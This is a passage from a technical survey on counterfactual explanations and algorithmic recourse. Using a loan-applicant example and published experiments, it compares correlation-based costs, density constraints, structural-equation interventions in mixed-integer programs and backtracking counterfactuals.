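The table covers linear models. With other models, which the 2019 program cannot handle, the rate for the method of Mothilal and colleagues reached 57.7 per cent.

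Not all of these errors concern causal effects. The cross-feature rules for Give Me Some Credit only keep threshold features consistent with each other, so that a person whose monthly income is at least $5,000 also counts as earning at least $3,000. The 2019 program broke the rules for 40.7 per cent of refused applicants in that dataset. The rate was only 2.2 per cent in the German data, where two of the four cross-feature rules link other features to age. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a search needs cross-feature rules, but it does not show how much of the bad advice came from missing causal knowledge and how much from inconsistent coding.

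## Using correlations as distances, density limits and learned predictors

Kothari and colleagues wrote their cross-feature rules by hand, which requires knowing how the features work. Causal models are often unknown, as *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) points out, so analysts have to estimate them from data or work them out with experts. Correlations are easier to obtain, because analysts can compute them from the model's training data. A search can use correlations in its cost function, in a limit on where the counterfactual may lie, or in a model that predicts one feature from the others.

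### Correlation in the cost

A cost that adds up separate changes makes a raise with no extra savings cheaper than the same raise with extra savings, although people with higher salaries usually have more savings. The Mahalanobis distance takes this pattern into account. It uses the covariance matrix Σ, which holds how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together:

d = √((x′ − x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x′ − x)),

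where x is the factual instance and x′ the counterfactual. Suppose there are two features, and let a and b be their changes in standard deviations (a measure of how far people's values typically are from the average). If ρ is the correlation between the features, the formula becomes

d² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²).

A correlation of 0 gives the ordinary distance. In the loan example, suppose salaries have a standard deviation of $20,000, savings have a standard deviation of $7,500, and the correlation between them is 0.8. Savings then rise on average by 0.8 × 7,500 / 20,000 = 0.3 dollars per dollar of salary, which matches the example's savings equation.

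A raise of $20,000 with no change in savings has a = 1 and b = 0, so its distance is √(1/0.36) = 1.67. If savings also rise by 0.8 standard deviations, or $6,000, the distance falls to 1, the lowest possible for that raise. If savings fall by one standard deviation, the distance is 3.16. But the formula treats the two features alike. Raising savings by $7,500 also has a distance of 1.67 if salary stays the same and 1 if salary rises by $16,000, although saving more does not cause salary to rise.

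Each change in the table brings the loan applicant exactly to the bank's threshold, if the applicant ends up with the values shown.

| Change | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|
| Salary +$8,316, savings +$3,337 | 0.46 |
| Salary +$10,000, savings +$3,000 | 0.50 |
| Savings +$5,000 | 1.11 |
| Salary +$25,000 | 2.08 |

The search would choose the top row. A raise of $8,316 adds only $2,495 to savings by itself, so the applicant would also have to put aside another $842. Someone who got the raise but didn't save that extra amount would be refused. Saving $5,000 works without any other change, but its distance is more than twice as large.

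Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues (2020), in *DACE*, used this distance in a mixed-integer linear program, because earlier methods often recommended unrealistic actions that ignored correlations and the risk of ending up as an outlier. A linear program cannot minimise squares. Němeček, Pevný and Mareček (2024), in *Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks*, describe DACE's distance as a version of the Mahalanobis distance based on absolute values. The loan example shows how such a version works. With ρ = 0.8, the squared distance splits into two squares:

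d² = a² + ((b − 0.8a) / 0.6)².

The part in brackets measures how far the change in savings is from the change we would predict from the raise. Replacing the squares with absolute values gives |a| + |b − 0.8a| / 0.6, which a linear program can minimise. With two features, this sum is at least d and at most 1.41 times d.

However, the analyst could equally start the split with savings, which gives |b| + |a − 0.8b| / 0.6. Minimising the salary-first version gives a $10,000 raise and $3,000 of extra savings, which is the amount a $10,000 raise actually produces. Minimising the savings-first version gives a $7,477 raise and $3,505 of extra savings, but a raise of that size produces only $2,243 of savings by itself. The linear version can therefore depend on the order of the features, and the correlation gives no reason to prefer either order.

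DACE adds an outlier score, the local outlier factor, to the objective it minimises. In its simplest form, the score divides the distance from the counterfactual to the nearest real record by the distance from that record to its own nearest neighbour. If the nearest approved applicant is 0.5 away and that applicant's nearest neighbour is 0.1 away, the score is 5, which suggests an outlier. The score complements the Mahalanobis distance, which measures the change but not whether the resulting point is an outlier. Including the score takes a lot of computation, because the number of constraints grows with the square of the number of records.

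### Limits on where the counterfactual may lie

Parmentier and Vidal check the destination with a constraint instead of a cost term, using an isolation forest, a standard tool for finding outliers. The forest consists of many decision trees, each of which takes a random sample of people and splits it at random until everyone is alone. An unusual person tends to be alone after a few splits, while a typical person takes more splits to separate because they have many similar neighbours. A profile's average depth across the trees therefore measures how typical it is.

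Parmentier and Vidal train this forest only on people in the wanted class. The program then represents the counterfactual's path through it in the same way as through the forest that makes the decision. Each tree has a yes-or-no variable for each level, which sends the path left or right, and a variable y for each node, which is 1 if the path passes through that node and 0 otherwise. The value of y is 1 at the top of the tree, and at every split it equals the sum of the values at the two branches, so the path ends in exactly one leaf. Other constraints connect the path to the features, so if the path takes the branch for salaries above $80,000, for example, the new salary must be above $80,000. Both forests use the same feature values, so a single profile has to satisfy the constraints of both.

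The plausibility constraint is then

Σₜ Σᵥ dₜᵥ yₜᵥ ≥ δ × (number of trees),

where dₜᵥ is the depth of leaf v in tree t and δ is the lowest average depth allowed. The depths are fixed numbers, so the constraint is linear. Suppose there are three trees and δ is 6, so that the depths must add up to at least 18. A profile that reaches depths 8, 5 and 7 is allowed, and one that reaches 3, 8 and 4 is not. Parmentier and Vidal set δ so that a tenth of the training data would count as outliers.

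They compared the results with and without this constraint on eight data sets.

| Data set | Plausible without the constraint | Plausible with it | Cost without | Cost with | Seconds without | Seconds with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 55% | 100% | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 1.82 |
| Credit-card default | 0% | 100% | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 1.54 |
| COMPAS (pretrial bail) | 25% | 100% | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
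| German credit | 25% | 100% | 0.09 | 1.13 | 0.60 | 1.71 |
| Online news | 100% | 100% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.34 | 1.64 |
| Phishing | 35% | 100% | 0.78 | 2.40 | 0.36 | 1.81 |
| Spam | 100% | 100% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2.71 | 4.43 |
| Student performance | 40% | 100% | 1.18 | 1.63 | 0.62 | 1.36 |

The third column shows 100 per cent because the program rejects every profile that the isolation forest counts as an outlier. The more informative result is that the lowest-cost answers were rarely plausible without this constraint. On the credit-card data none of them were, and the plausible answers had almost 19 times the cost. Solving time roughly doubled overall, with increases ranging from 1.2 to 5 times. Parmentier and Vidal deny that this is a trade-off between cost and plausibility, because a misleading target doesn't help anyone reach a goal. But the experiment did not test whether people could reach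 the higher-cost targets.

Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, limit the density of the data around the counterfactual. They describe people in the wanted class with a Gaussian mixture, which treats the data as several overlapping bell-shaped clusters. The density at a point is the sum of the clusters' contributions, and requiring this sum to be at least δ gives a region with an awkward shape. They therefore use only the largest contribution. This never overstates the density, and it understates it at most by a factor equal to the number of clusters. For a single cluster, taking logarithms turns the limit into

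(x′ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x′ − μ) + c ≤ −2 log δ,

where μ is the centre of the cluster, Σ its covariance matrix and c a constant that depends on its weight and spread. The left side contains the squared Mahalanobis distance again, this time from the centre of the cluster instead of from the applicant, so the allowed region is an ellipse. For many common models, the resulting problem is convex, which means that a solver cannot get stuck at a second-best answer. The method solves it once for each cluster and keeps the answer nearest to the applicant.

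Artelt and Hammer tested the density limit on five data sets with two kinds of model. It raised both the density and the distance in every case. For the linear model (softmax regression) on measurements of wines, the median distance rose from 5.19 to 49.59. For the linear model on house prices, the distance nearly doubled for a very small gain in density. The time per person rose from about 30 to 70 milliseconds. On images of handwritten digits, most counterfactuals looked like the requested digit with the limit and still looked like the original digit without it. Artelt and Hammer note that looking at some samples does not replace a study with users.

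They set the threshold at the median density of the training examples in the wanted class, so about half of the people already in that class would fail it. Němeček and colleagues tested a similar threshold in a mixed-integer program with a neural network as the model. Gaussian mixtures cannot handle categories such as type of housing, so they used a sum-product network, which computes the likelihood of a whole profile by multiplying and averaging simpler distributions. With a limit of two minutes per problem, the median threshold produced a valid answer for only 60 per cent of people in the Give Me Some Credit data and 90.6 per cent in the Adult data, mostly because the program ran out of time on the rest. When the program had no threshold and rewarded likelihood in the cost function instead, it found answers for everyone in both data sets. In the credit data, the answers that met the threshold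 changed 4.4 features on average, compared with 2.1 for a search without a likelihood term.

Maragno, Röber and Birbil (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations Using Optimization With Constraint Learning*, build the limit directly from records. They use linear constraints to require the counterfactual to be a weighted average of real people in the wanted class, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. If one approved applicant earns $60,000 and has $40,000 in savings and another earns $100,000 and has $30,000, the program may recommend $80,000 and $35,000. The region these averages cover can include empty space between groups of people, so they suggest clustering the data first. They also allow a margin around the region, partly because with more than a hundred features new points almost never fall inside it. In a test on 30 people from the Adult data, adding the region constraint made the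 average change in numerical features about four and a half times as large.

People may also learn less from plausible counterfactuals than from the closest ones. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022) reports this result from a user study in an abstract setting. The result concerns how well people understand a system, so it leaves open which kind of advice they could act on more easily.

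### Predicting one feature from the others

A density limit can exclude a high salary with low savings, but it does not estimate how much an applicant would save after a raise. Artelt and Hammer (2021), in *Convex optimization for actionable & plausible counterfactual explanations*, use the correlation matrix R for this purpose. The search chooses an action δ, and the new profile is

x′ = x + Rδ,

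with the features in standard deviations. Each entry of R gives the change in one feature per unit of action on another. In the loan example, a $10,000 raise is an action of 0.5 on salary, so the formula predicts that savings will rise by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 standard deviations, or $3,000. That is correct.

But R is symmetric, so the formula also predicts that extra savings will raise the applicant's salary. If the search minimises the total size of the action in standard deviations, it recommends saving $3,505 and predicts a resulting raise of $7,477. The applicant saves the money, but the salary stays where it was, so the total rises by only $17,523 of the $25,000 needed and the bank refuses again. The independent search would have recommended saving $5,000, which would have been enough.

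Artelt and Hammer acknowledge that a correlation need not be causal and that their formula leaves out non-linear links and the order of changes. They argue that including linear dependencies is still better than assuming that all features are independent. The loan example supports this argument when the applicant acts on salary but contradicts it when the applicant acts on savings. In their experiments on measurements of irises, wines and breast tumours, the correlation matrix changed the answers, and in the tumour data it also changed which features the search selected. The experiments don't show whether the predicted side effects would occur.

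*CARE* (Rasouli and Yu, 2021) first measures how strongly each pair of features is associated. It then trains a small model to predict each feature from those associated with it, using decision trees for categorical features and a form of linear regression for numerical ones. It tests each model on held-out records and keeps only those that score at or above the median. During the search, for each feature that a candidate counterfactual changes, CARE predicts a value from the candidate's other features. The penalty is the gap between the proposed and predicted values, multiplied by the model's test score so that more reliable models get more weight.

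Suppose CARE had learned that savings are 30 per cent of salary. If an applicant who earns $75,000 raised their savings from $25,000 to $30,000, CARE would predict savings of $22,500 and penalise the $7,500 gap. Of that gap, $2,500 is the applicant's noise term, which was there before they acted. The penalty therefore pulls everyone towards the average for their profile and counts against an action that would work.

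Rasouli and Yu demonstrate the penalty on a divorced woman in the Adult data. Without it, the search recommended a profile that was married, listed as "husband" and still female. With it, the search made the profile consistent by changing her sex to male. Preventing that change required a separate constraint to keep sex fixed. In tests on 500 people from these data, the penalty reduced the average disagreement from 0.18 to 0.00. But the features they checked were mostly different codings of closely related facts, such as education as a category and as a number, or marital status, relationship and sex. The test shows that the method keeps such codings consistent, which matters, but it gives little evidence about the effects of actions.

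Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa (2025), in *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints*, also penalise departures from learned linear relations and conditional probabilities. Experts can supply or correct these relations. The relations form a directed graph, which Bobek and colleagues treat as a description of plausible profiles, not as a universally valid causal model.

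Maragno and colleagues embed the fitted model in the program itself, an approach known as optimisation with constraint learning. The solver treats a trained regression, tree ensemble or neural network as a set of linear and whole-number constraints, much as it treats the model that makes the decision. If c predicts a feature from its direct causes, the constraint is

new value = old value + c(new causes) − c(old causes).

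Only the difference between two predictions matters, so the applicant keeps their noise term, which CARE's penalty treats as an error. A model that has learned the 30 per cent rule therefore predicts the correct $28,000 in savings after a $10,000 raise.

Maragno and colleagues demonstrate their method on the German credit data. Karimi and colleagues had supplied part of a causal model for this data, in which the duration of a loan affects its amount, and Maragno and colleagues trained a small neural network to learn that effect. They then added the constraints in stages. With only validity, distance and consistent categories, the nearest answer included a negative loan amount. After they added rules on what people can change, one suggestion was only to become older. Limiting answers to weighted averages of real people produced more sensible combinations. They added the learned link between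 duration and amount last. They warn that the constraints together can rule out every answer, and recommend adding them one at a time.

The shape of this link comes from the data, but its direction comes from the causal model. A program built on the assumption that savings determine salary would fit a slope of 0.8 × 20,000 / 7,500 = 2.13, so each extra dollar of savings would seem to add $2.13 to salary. It would then recommend saving $3,505, the same failing advice produced by the correlation matrix. Both models predict well on past records, so checking their accuracy on held-back data would not reveal the mistake.

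### Features with a common cause

In the loan example, one direction of the prediction is correct, but neither is correct if a third factor drives both features. Suppose that savings and home value both depend on family wealth, that neither affects the other, and that their correlation is again 0.8. A lender measures both in standard deviations, adds them and refuses an applicant who is average on both, because the total is 0.9 too low. The applicant cannot change the home's value, but raising savings by 0.9 would be enough.

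Each use of the correlation treats this action differently:

- The correlation matrix predicts that raising savings by 0.5 will raise the home's value by 0.4. The applicant follows the advice, the home's value stays the same, and the total is still 0.4 too low.
- An equality constraint that makes the home's value rise by 0.8 for each unit of savings forbids saving alone. If the analyst also marks the home's value as fixed, the program reports that the applicant has no recourse.
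- The Mahalanobis distance is 1.5 for saving alone and 0.47 for raising both features by 0.45, so the search prefers a change that the applicant cannot make.
- CARE's penalty predicts average savings from an average home and counts the extra 0.9 as a disagreement. This makes the action more costly without ruling it out.

Whether a density limit excludes the action depends on the threshold. If approved applicants followed the same bell-shaped distribution, 32 per cent of them would be further from the centre than this applicant would be after saving. A threshold that excludes the least typical tenth would therefore allow the action, but a threshold at the median density would exclude it.

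The correlation is misleading here because putting money in a savings account doesn't change the family wealth that causes both features. The job change described by Barocas and colleagues has the same structure, with the move to a new employer as the common cause.

Some patterns in the data justify a firm constraint. Bobek and colleagues give the example that the probability of pregnancy is 0 for a man, and no change to the other features would make that combination possible. Large savings with an average home are merely less common. A model fitted to the data may not distinguish the two cases, because both combinations are infrequent and may be absent from a small data set. Someone who knows the subject has to decide which combinations are impossible and which are only rare.

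### Regions where the model has no data

Density limits can be justified without treating correlations as causes, because a model is unreliable where it has few or no examples. Parmentier and Vidal illustrate this with a random forest trained on two measurements of iris flowers. Without a plausibility constraint, the nearest counterfactual falls in a sparse region that the forest happens to assign to the wanted class, far from most flowers of that class. Rasouli and Yu call such regions artefacts of the model. They require a counterfactual to be close to real data and connected to other members of the wanted class by a chain of short steps between records. In their iris example, one counterfactual is close to real data but not connected to any dense group.

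Artelt and Hammer (2020) give some evidence that density limits make the answers depend less on the model. They prove that the nearest plausible counterfactual is the same for every classifier that makes no errors, because the density limit alone determines it. In the iris data, the median distance without the limit was 1.80 for the linear model and 1.19 for the decision tree. With the limit, it was 4.06 for both. The distances for handwritten digits were also close with the limit, at 110.10 and 114.78. In the other three data sets, the distances still differed considerably, for example 81.47 and 22.27 for breast tumours. Artelt and Hammer suggest that those models were further from perfect. Where the answers agree, a lender could replace its model without making its earlier advice useless.

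This argument supports preferring well-populated regions, but it does not show that an action leading to a sparse region will fail. As long as the lender keeps the same model, an applicant who reaches a profile the model approves gets the loan, however unusual the profile. In the example with the home, saving alone works under the lender's rule, though the lender may have little experience with such customers. A search that penalizes low density could still offer this action, with a warning that the model's decision there rests on few cases, whereas a strict limit removes the option without explanation.

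A program also has to apply a density limit to the profile that the applicant will actually reach. Suppose a search recommends the $25,000 raise on the assumption that savings stay at $25,000. That profile is 2.08 from the applicant's present one in Mahalanobis distance, and a limit based on past records might reject it as too unusual, even though the raise works. In fact, savings rise to $32,500, so the distance is only 1.25 and the combination of salary and savings is ordinary. To test this profile, the program needs the equation that gives savings from salary.

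## Structural equations as constraints

If the equation for savings is known, the search can choose an action and use the equation to compute the resulting profile, instead of choosing a profile and leaving the applicant to reach it. Karimi and colleagues call this approach recourse through minimal interventions.

### Minimal interventions

Let x be the factual instance, A a set of interventions and x′ the structural counterfactual, the profile the person would have after carrying out A. The task is to

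minimise cost(A; x)

subject to h(x′) ≠ h(x), x′ = S_A(S⁻¹(x)), x′ ∈ P and A ∈ F.

S stands for the structural equations. S⁻¹ computes the person's noise terms from their current values, and S_A computes the new values from those noise terms after the interventions have replaced some of the equations. P and F are still the plausible profiles and the actions open to this person. The cost covers only the person's deliberate actions, while the decision and plausibility constraints apply to the resulting profile.

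Karimi and colleagues prove that the best intervention never has a higher cost than following a counterfactual explanation, provided that following it would work, because the counterfactual's list of changes is itself one of the actions the search can choose. This condition fails in the cash loan example from Plečko and colleagues, where the lender looks at income minus expenditure. A person who spends half of any extra income needs a rise of 1, but the independent search recommends only 0.5, which is not enough. The minimal intervention therefore has twice the cost of the recommended one.

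To solve the problem, the search needs a formula for x′. Karimi and colleagues derive one for additive noise models, in which each feature is a function f of its parents plus a noise term. The noise term of feature i is its present value minus the value that its parents predict, xᵢ − fᵢ(old parents). If the person does not act on the feature, its new value is fᵢ(new parents) plus the same noise. This gives

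xᵢ′ = xᵢ + δᵢ, if the person sets feature i, and

xᵢ′ = xᵢ + fᵢ(new parents) − fᵢ(old parents), if not.

A feature that the person sets takes the chosen value, regardless of its parents' values. Any other feature keeps its noise term and changes with its parents. The lower line is the constraint that Maragno and colleagues use for a learned effect. On its own, it would prevent an applicant from saving more without a raise. The upper line removes this restriction, because an applicant who sets savings directly no longer has to satisfy the savings equation.

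The noise does not have to be additive, as long as the present values determine it. Suppose that each person saves a fixed share of salary and that the share is the noise term:

savings := noise × salary.

The applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 then has a share of one third. A raise of s adds s/3 to savings, so the total rises by s + 5s/3, and a raise of $9,375 is enough. With the additive equation, the applicant needs a raise of $10,000. Both equations fit this applicant's record equally well, so advice of this kind depends on knowing the form of the equation as well as the causal arrow. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) still assumes that the whole causal model is known, although in practice it rarely is.

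### Writing the equations into a linear program

Karimi and colleagues solved their examples by extending MACE, a tool that finds counterfactuals using satisfiability solvers. A satisfiability solver checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. If the structural equations are linear, the same formula can also be included in a mixed-integer linear program.

Let Δᵢ be the total change in feature i, and let wᵢⱼ be the weight of parent j in its equation. Subtracting the old equation from the new one cancels the noise term, so a feature that nobody acts on satisfies Δᵢ − Σⱼ wᵢⱼΔⱼ = 0. If the person does act on it, the difference is no longer zero:

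Δᵢ − Σⱼ wᵢⱼΔⱼ = aᵢ.

The quantity aᵢ is the part of the change that the parents do not cause, so the person has to cause it. For a feature without parents, aᵢ is the whole change.

To let the person set a feature directly, the program needs a way to turn its equation off. An indicator zᵢ, which is 1 if the person sets the feature and 0 otherwise, does this together with a large constant M:

−M zᵢ ≤ Δᵢ − Σⱼ wᵢⱼΔⱼ ≤ M zᵢ.

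If zᵢ is 0, both limits are 0 and the equation must hold. If zᵢ is 1, the feature can take any value within the limits. The cost also has to depend on zᵢ, because the person should pay for a change they make but not for one that follows from something else. Let eᵢ be the amount charged:

eᵢ ≥ Δᵢ − M(1 − zᵢ), eᵢ ≥ −Δᵢ − M(1 − zᵢ) and eᵢ ≥ 0.

If zᵢ is 1, eᵢ must be at least the size of the change, whether the feature rises or falls. If zᵢ is 0, eᵢ can be 0. The program minimises the weighted sum of the eᵢ.

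Such switches are common in mixed-integer programming. *CoCo* (2021) uses them to control robots. *Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Discovery with Unknown Hard-Intervention Targets* (2026) learns a causal graph from data and uses a switch to turn off the arrows into a variable that an experimenter has set.

The constant M has to be large enough to permit every allowed change. Suppose the applicant's salary can rise by up to $50,000 and savings can rise or fall by up to $25,000. The gap between v and 0.3s is then at most $40,000, which occurs when a $50,000 raise should add $15,000 to savings but savings fall by $25,000 instead. With M = 4,000, the program would wrongly exclude the plan to save an extra $5,000.

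A very large M makes the program harder to solve. Solvers start with a relaxed version that allows fractional indicators. With M = 40,000, this version can set z to 0.125 and raise savings by $5,000 at no cost. The lower bound on the cost is then 0, which does not help the solver discard any branch. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Additive Models with Optimization and Statistical Guarantees* (2025), which also concerns learning causal graphs, notes that a smaller M can speed up the computation. In recourse, the permitted range of each feature gives a safe value for M.

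The program stays linear only if the weights are fixed numbers, because the product of an unknown weight and an unknown change is not linear. If an equation multiplies two parents, at least one of them must be a yes-or-no feature, so that linear constraints with another large constant can replace the product. An equation that is a decision tree or a neural network made of linear pieces can be represented exactly, as Maragno and colleagues describe, but a smooth curve has to be approximated with straight segments.

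One action can also set several features at once. Karimi and colleagues leave this case to later work, but its simplest form is easy to write. If j is 1 when an applicant moves to a new employer and 0 otherwise, the new length of employment is the present length multiplied by (1 − j). This is linear in j because the present length is a known number. The same j can also appear in the limit on the applicant's raise, so that moving allows a larger one.

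### Features that change only as a consequence

With equations in the program, an analyst can distinguish features that a person cannot act on from features that cannot change. A credit score is mutable but not actionable, so the analyst fixes its zᵢ at 0 and lets it change with its causal parents.

For an immutable feature, Karimi and colleagues also forbid actions on all its ancestors, so that no action can affect it. In their example, treating race as immutable means treating birthplace as immutable too. Requiring only Δᵢ = 0 would be weaker, because the person could still change two ancestors whose effects on the feature cancel out.

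### The loan example solved

In the loan example, the savings equation has the weight 0.3, and salary has no parents. With s for the rise in salary, v for the rise in savings and z for the choice to set savings directly, the program is

minimise s / 75,000 + e / 25,000

subject to s + 5v ≥ 25,000, s ≥ 0,

−M z ≤ v − 0.3s ≤ M z,

e ≥ v − M(1 − z), e ≥ −v − M(1 − z) and e ≥ 0.

The applicant can set salary, savings or both.

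| What the applicant sets | Lowest-cost plan that gets the loan | Salary and savings afterwards | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | Salary +$10,000 | $85,000 and $28,000 | 0.133 |
| Savings | Savings +$5,000 | $75,000 and $30,000 | 0.200 |
| Both | Savings +$5,000, salary unchanged | $75,000 and $30,000 | 0.200 |

The best answer is the raise. The applicant's noise term stays at $2,500, so savings rise to $28,000. The raise has an objective value of 0.133, and the $3,000 increase in savings that follows adds nothing to it. When the analyst wrote the relation as the plain equation v = 0.3s, the same outcome had an objective value of 0.253 and saving alone was infeasible. Here saving alone is feasible, with an objective value of 0.200, so an applicant who can't get a raise can save instead.

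The advice changes because of the relative cost of the two actions. An independent search calculates that the applicant needs either a $25,000 raise or $5,000 more in savings, so it recommends the raise only if a dollar of salary costs less than a fifth as much as a dollar of savings. With the equation, a $10,000 raise is enough, so the raise is better whenever a dollar of salary costs less than half as much. In this example it costs a third as much, so the two searches give different recommendations. If it cost more than half as much, both would recommend saving.

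The program also depends on the direction of the arrow, unlike the inequalities between salary and savings. The switch z belongs to the savings equation, so a raise affects savings but extra savings do not affect salary. An analyst who believed that savings determine salary would attach the equation and the switch to salary instead.

### Setting a value and adding to it

The interventions discussed so far, which Karimi and colleagues call structural, replace a feature's equation with a chosen value. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) also uses structural interventions, in which an action sets a feature to its present value plus a prescribed change, regardless of changes in its parents.

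This is often the wrong description of what people do. Someone who borrows money from their family to increase their savings will normally go on saving part of their salary as well. Karimi and colleagues therefore define additive interventions, which leave the equation in force and add to its result:

xᵢ′ = xᵢ + fᵢ(new parents) − fᵢ(old parents) + δᵢ.

Whether an intervention is additive or structural depends on the feature. Their example of an additive action is a dose of insulin, which adds to the insulin in a patient's blood but does not turn off the body's own regulation. Amputation, by contrast, is structural. The farming team that moves its rice paddy uphill could build a climate-controlled greenhouse, which would be a structural intervention on temperature because it cancels the effect of altitude.

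The additive version is easier to write as a linear program. The action is aᵢ, so the program needs neither the indicator nor the constant M, and the cost depends on the size of aᵢ.

Both versions give the same answer in the loan example, but they can differ when the applicant has to combine actions. Suppose that the raise cannot exceed $6,000. In the additive version, this raise adds $1,800 to savings, and the applicant has to save $2,000 more. The total rises by 6,000 + 5 × 3,800 = $25,000, at a cost of 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.16. In the structural version, setting savings $3,800 higher costs 0.152, because the cost includes the $1,800 that the raise would have added anyway. The combination then costs 0.232, so the program's solution is to save $5,000 without a raise, at a cost of 0.20.

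The structural version can also understate the cost of an action. Karimi and colleagues object that earlier methods treat holding a feature still as having no cost, but their own cost function does the same, because it adds up only the sizes of the changes. Suppose that in the cash loan example the person can also control their expenditure, and that they normally spend half of any extra income. The structural program can raise income by 0.5 and set expenditure to its present value, at a cost of 0.5 for the income and nothing for the expenditure. But the person has to forgo the 0.25 they would otherwise have spent, which the additive version includes in the cost. An analyst who prefers structural interventions can instead add a fixed cost for every feature that the person sets.

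### What minimal interventions saved in experiments

Karimi and colleagues tested the method on the loan example and on four features of the German credit data: gender, age, amount of credit and repayment period. In their causal graph, gender and age affect the amount, and the amount affects the period. Gender could not change, age could only increase, and the person could choose the amount. The repayment period could change only as a result of a change in the amount. They estimated the equations by linear regression and used a logistic regression and a decision tree to predict which customers are risky.

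The model classed a 32-year-old man who wanted $1,938 over 24 months as risky. A search without the structural equations recommended waiting six years. The minimal intervention was to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. This took 42 per cent less effort by the same cost function as in the loan example.

Across 50 people the models had rejected, the earlier approach required on average 39 per cent (± 24) more effort for the logistic regression and 65 per cent (± 8) more for the decision tree.

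The new method was certain to do no worse than any older advice that worked, so the experiment measured only how much it reduced the effort required. The reduction probably comes largely from the repayment period, which the older search had to leave unchanged and the new one could shorten through a smaller loan. The same estimated equations produced the recommendations and predicted their results, so the test could not reveal an error in how the regression related the period to the amount. The comparison also did not count how often the older advice would have failed. Waiting six years would have changed the predicted amount of credit, since age affects it in this graph.

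### Changing the noise instead of the equations

An intervention keeps the person's noise terms and overrides an equation, while backtracking keeps every equation and changes the noise. Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022) formalize this alternative in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*. They start from the point that, in a deterministic model, an event could have been different only if a causal law had been broken or the background conditions had been different. The philosopher David Lewis took the first view and spoke of "small miracles", and Pearl's interventions are a precise version of it. Backtracking takes the second view and traces the difference back to earlier causes.

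Their firing squad example shows how much the answers can differ. A court orders an execution, the captain signals, two riflemen shoot and the prisoner dies. Suppose one rifleman had not shot. Under an intervention, the court's order and the signal remain, so the other rifleman shoots and the prisoner still dies. Under backtracking, the rifleman always obeys the signal, so there was no signal and therefore no order. The other rifleman did not shoot either, and the prisoner is alive.

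Suppose the applicant in the loan example had $30,000 in savings. An intervention on savings leaves salary at $75,000. Backtracking requires the savings equation to hold, so the extra $5,000 must come from a higher salary, a larger noise term (such as greater thrift), or both. The noise term would rise from $2,500 to $7,500 if thrift accounted for all of it, and salary would rise to $91,667 if salary did, with infinitely many combinations in between.

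To choose among them, von Kügelgen and colleagues add a backtracking conditional, a probability distribution specified by the user that gives higher probability to noise terms close to the actual ones. If one noise term is much less likely to vary than another, nearly all of the change falls on the other. In the loan example, suppose that salaries have a standard deviation of $20,000 and the noise in savings has a standard deviation of $4,500. Minimizing the sum of squared changes, each divided by its standard deviation, raises the salary by $10,667 and the noise term by $1,800.

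This sum of squares is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which correlation-based searches minimize. The nearest backtracking counterfactual for an approved loan is therefore the same one found with that distance, with salary $8,316 higher and savings $3,337 higher. It would also be the same if savings determined salary. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove a related result, that two causal models give the same backtracking counterfactuals if they produce the same features from the same noise terms, even if their arrows differ. Their example is two features, X and Y, that are always equal because X causes Y, Y causes X, or a common cause determines both. All three models give the same backtracking counterfactuals, although an intervention on X would change Y only in the model where X causes Y.

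In the additive version, aᵢ is added to the result of an equation, and changing the noise term by the same amount has exactly the same effect on the profile. The two readings can therefore share the linear program's constraints and differ in what aᵢ means. For advice, it is something the applicant does, such as saving an extra $2,000, while for an explanation of the past, it is a difference in circumstances that the applicant may not have been able to control.

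Von Kügelgen and colleagues also sketch a way to combine the readings. They give each feature an extra variable that, like the switch zᵢ, either keeps the feature's equation or replaces it with a set value. This also covers questions that backtracking cannot answer, such as what would happen if two features that the equations force to be equal had different values. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) likewise finds that one can move smoothly between allowing and forbidding backtracking by choosing which variables to hold fixed.

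### Advice and explanation

Von Kügelgen and colleagues think the two readings suit different tasks. Interventions are right for recourse, because advice to raise income by $5,000 must account for all the effects of the raise. Backtracking is promising for people who want to understand, diagnose or contest a decision. It leaves the causal laws intact, so its counterfactuals stay closer to real data. It also resembles how people reason. In psychological studies they cite, people asked about the causes of an imagined event were more likely to backtrack, while most people asked about its effects did not.

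In the loan example, "If your savings had been $30,000, your salary would probably have been higher" is a reasonable statement about the past. Read as advice, it would lead the applicant to expect that saving more will raise their salary, the same mistake that came from using the correlation matrix.

In *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations*, Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023) made backtracking practical for images by representing each structural equation with a neural network. Their method searches for the smallest change in the noise terms that produces the requested feature. They tested it on handwritten digits in which thicker strokes cause greater brightness. When they asked for a brighter digit, backtracking also made it thicker, while an intervention changed only the brightness and could produce bright, thin digits unlike any in the data. When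 they asked for a thicker digit, the two methods gave the same answer, because thickness has no parents that backtracking could change.

They also trained the model with the arrow reversed, and the answers about thickness then varied with the choice of distance, which should not happen. So the direction of an arrow makes no difference in the loan example with squared distances, but it can matter when the equations are more complex.

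In their other experiment, they used photographs of celebrities and asked what would have been different if an elderly woman had a beard. The method changed her gender, which increased baldness, and left her age alone, whereas a search without a causal model left baldness unchanged. The result describes which attributes go with a beard in these photographs, but nobody could use it as a plan.

### A framework that relates the two readings

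Fatemi, Sharifian and Yassaee (2025), in *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations*, disagree with this division of labour and use backtracking to give advice. Their method, BRACE, minimises

distance(x, x′) + λ × distance(u, u′),

subject to the model giving the wanted decision for x′, where u and u′ are the actual and counterfactual noise terms and all the equations hold. With λ = 0, this is the ordinary search for the nearest counterfactual. As λ grows without limit, it becomes the method of Kladny and colleagues.

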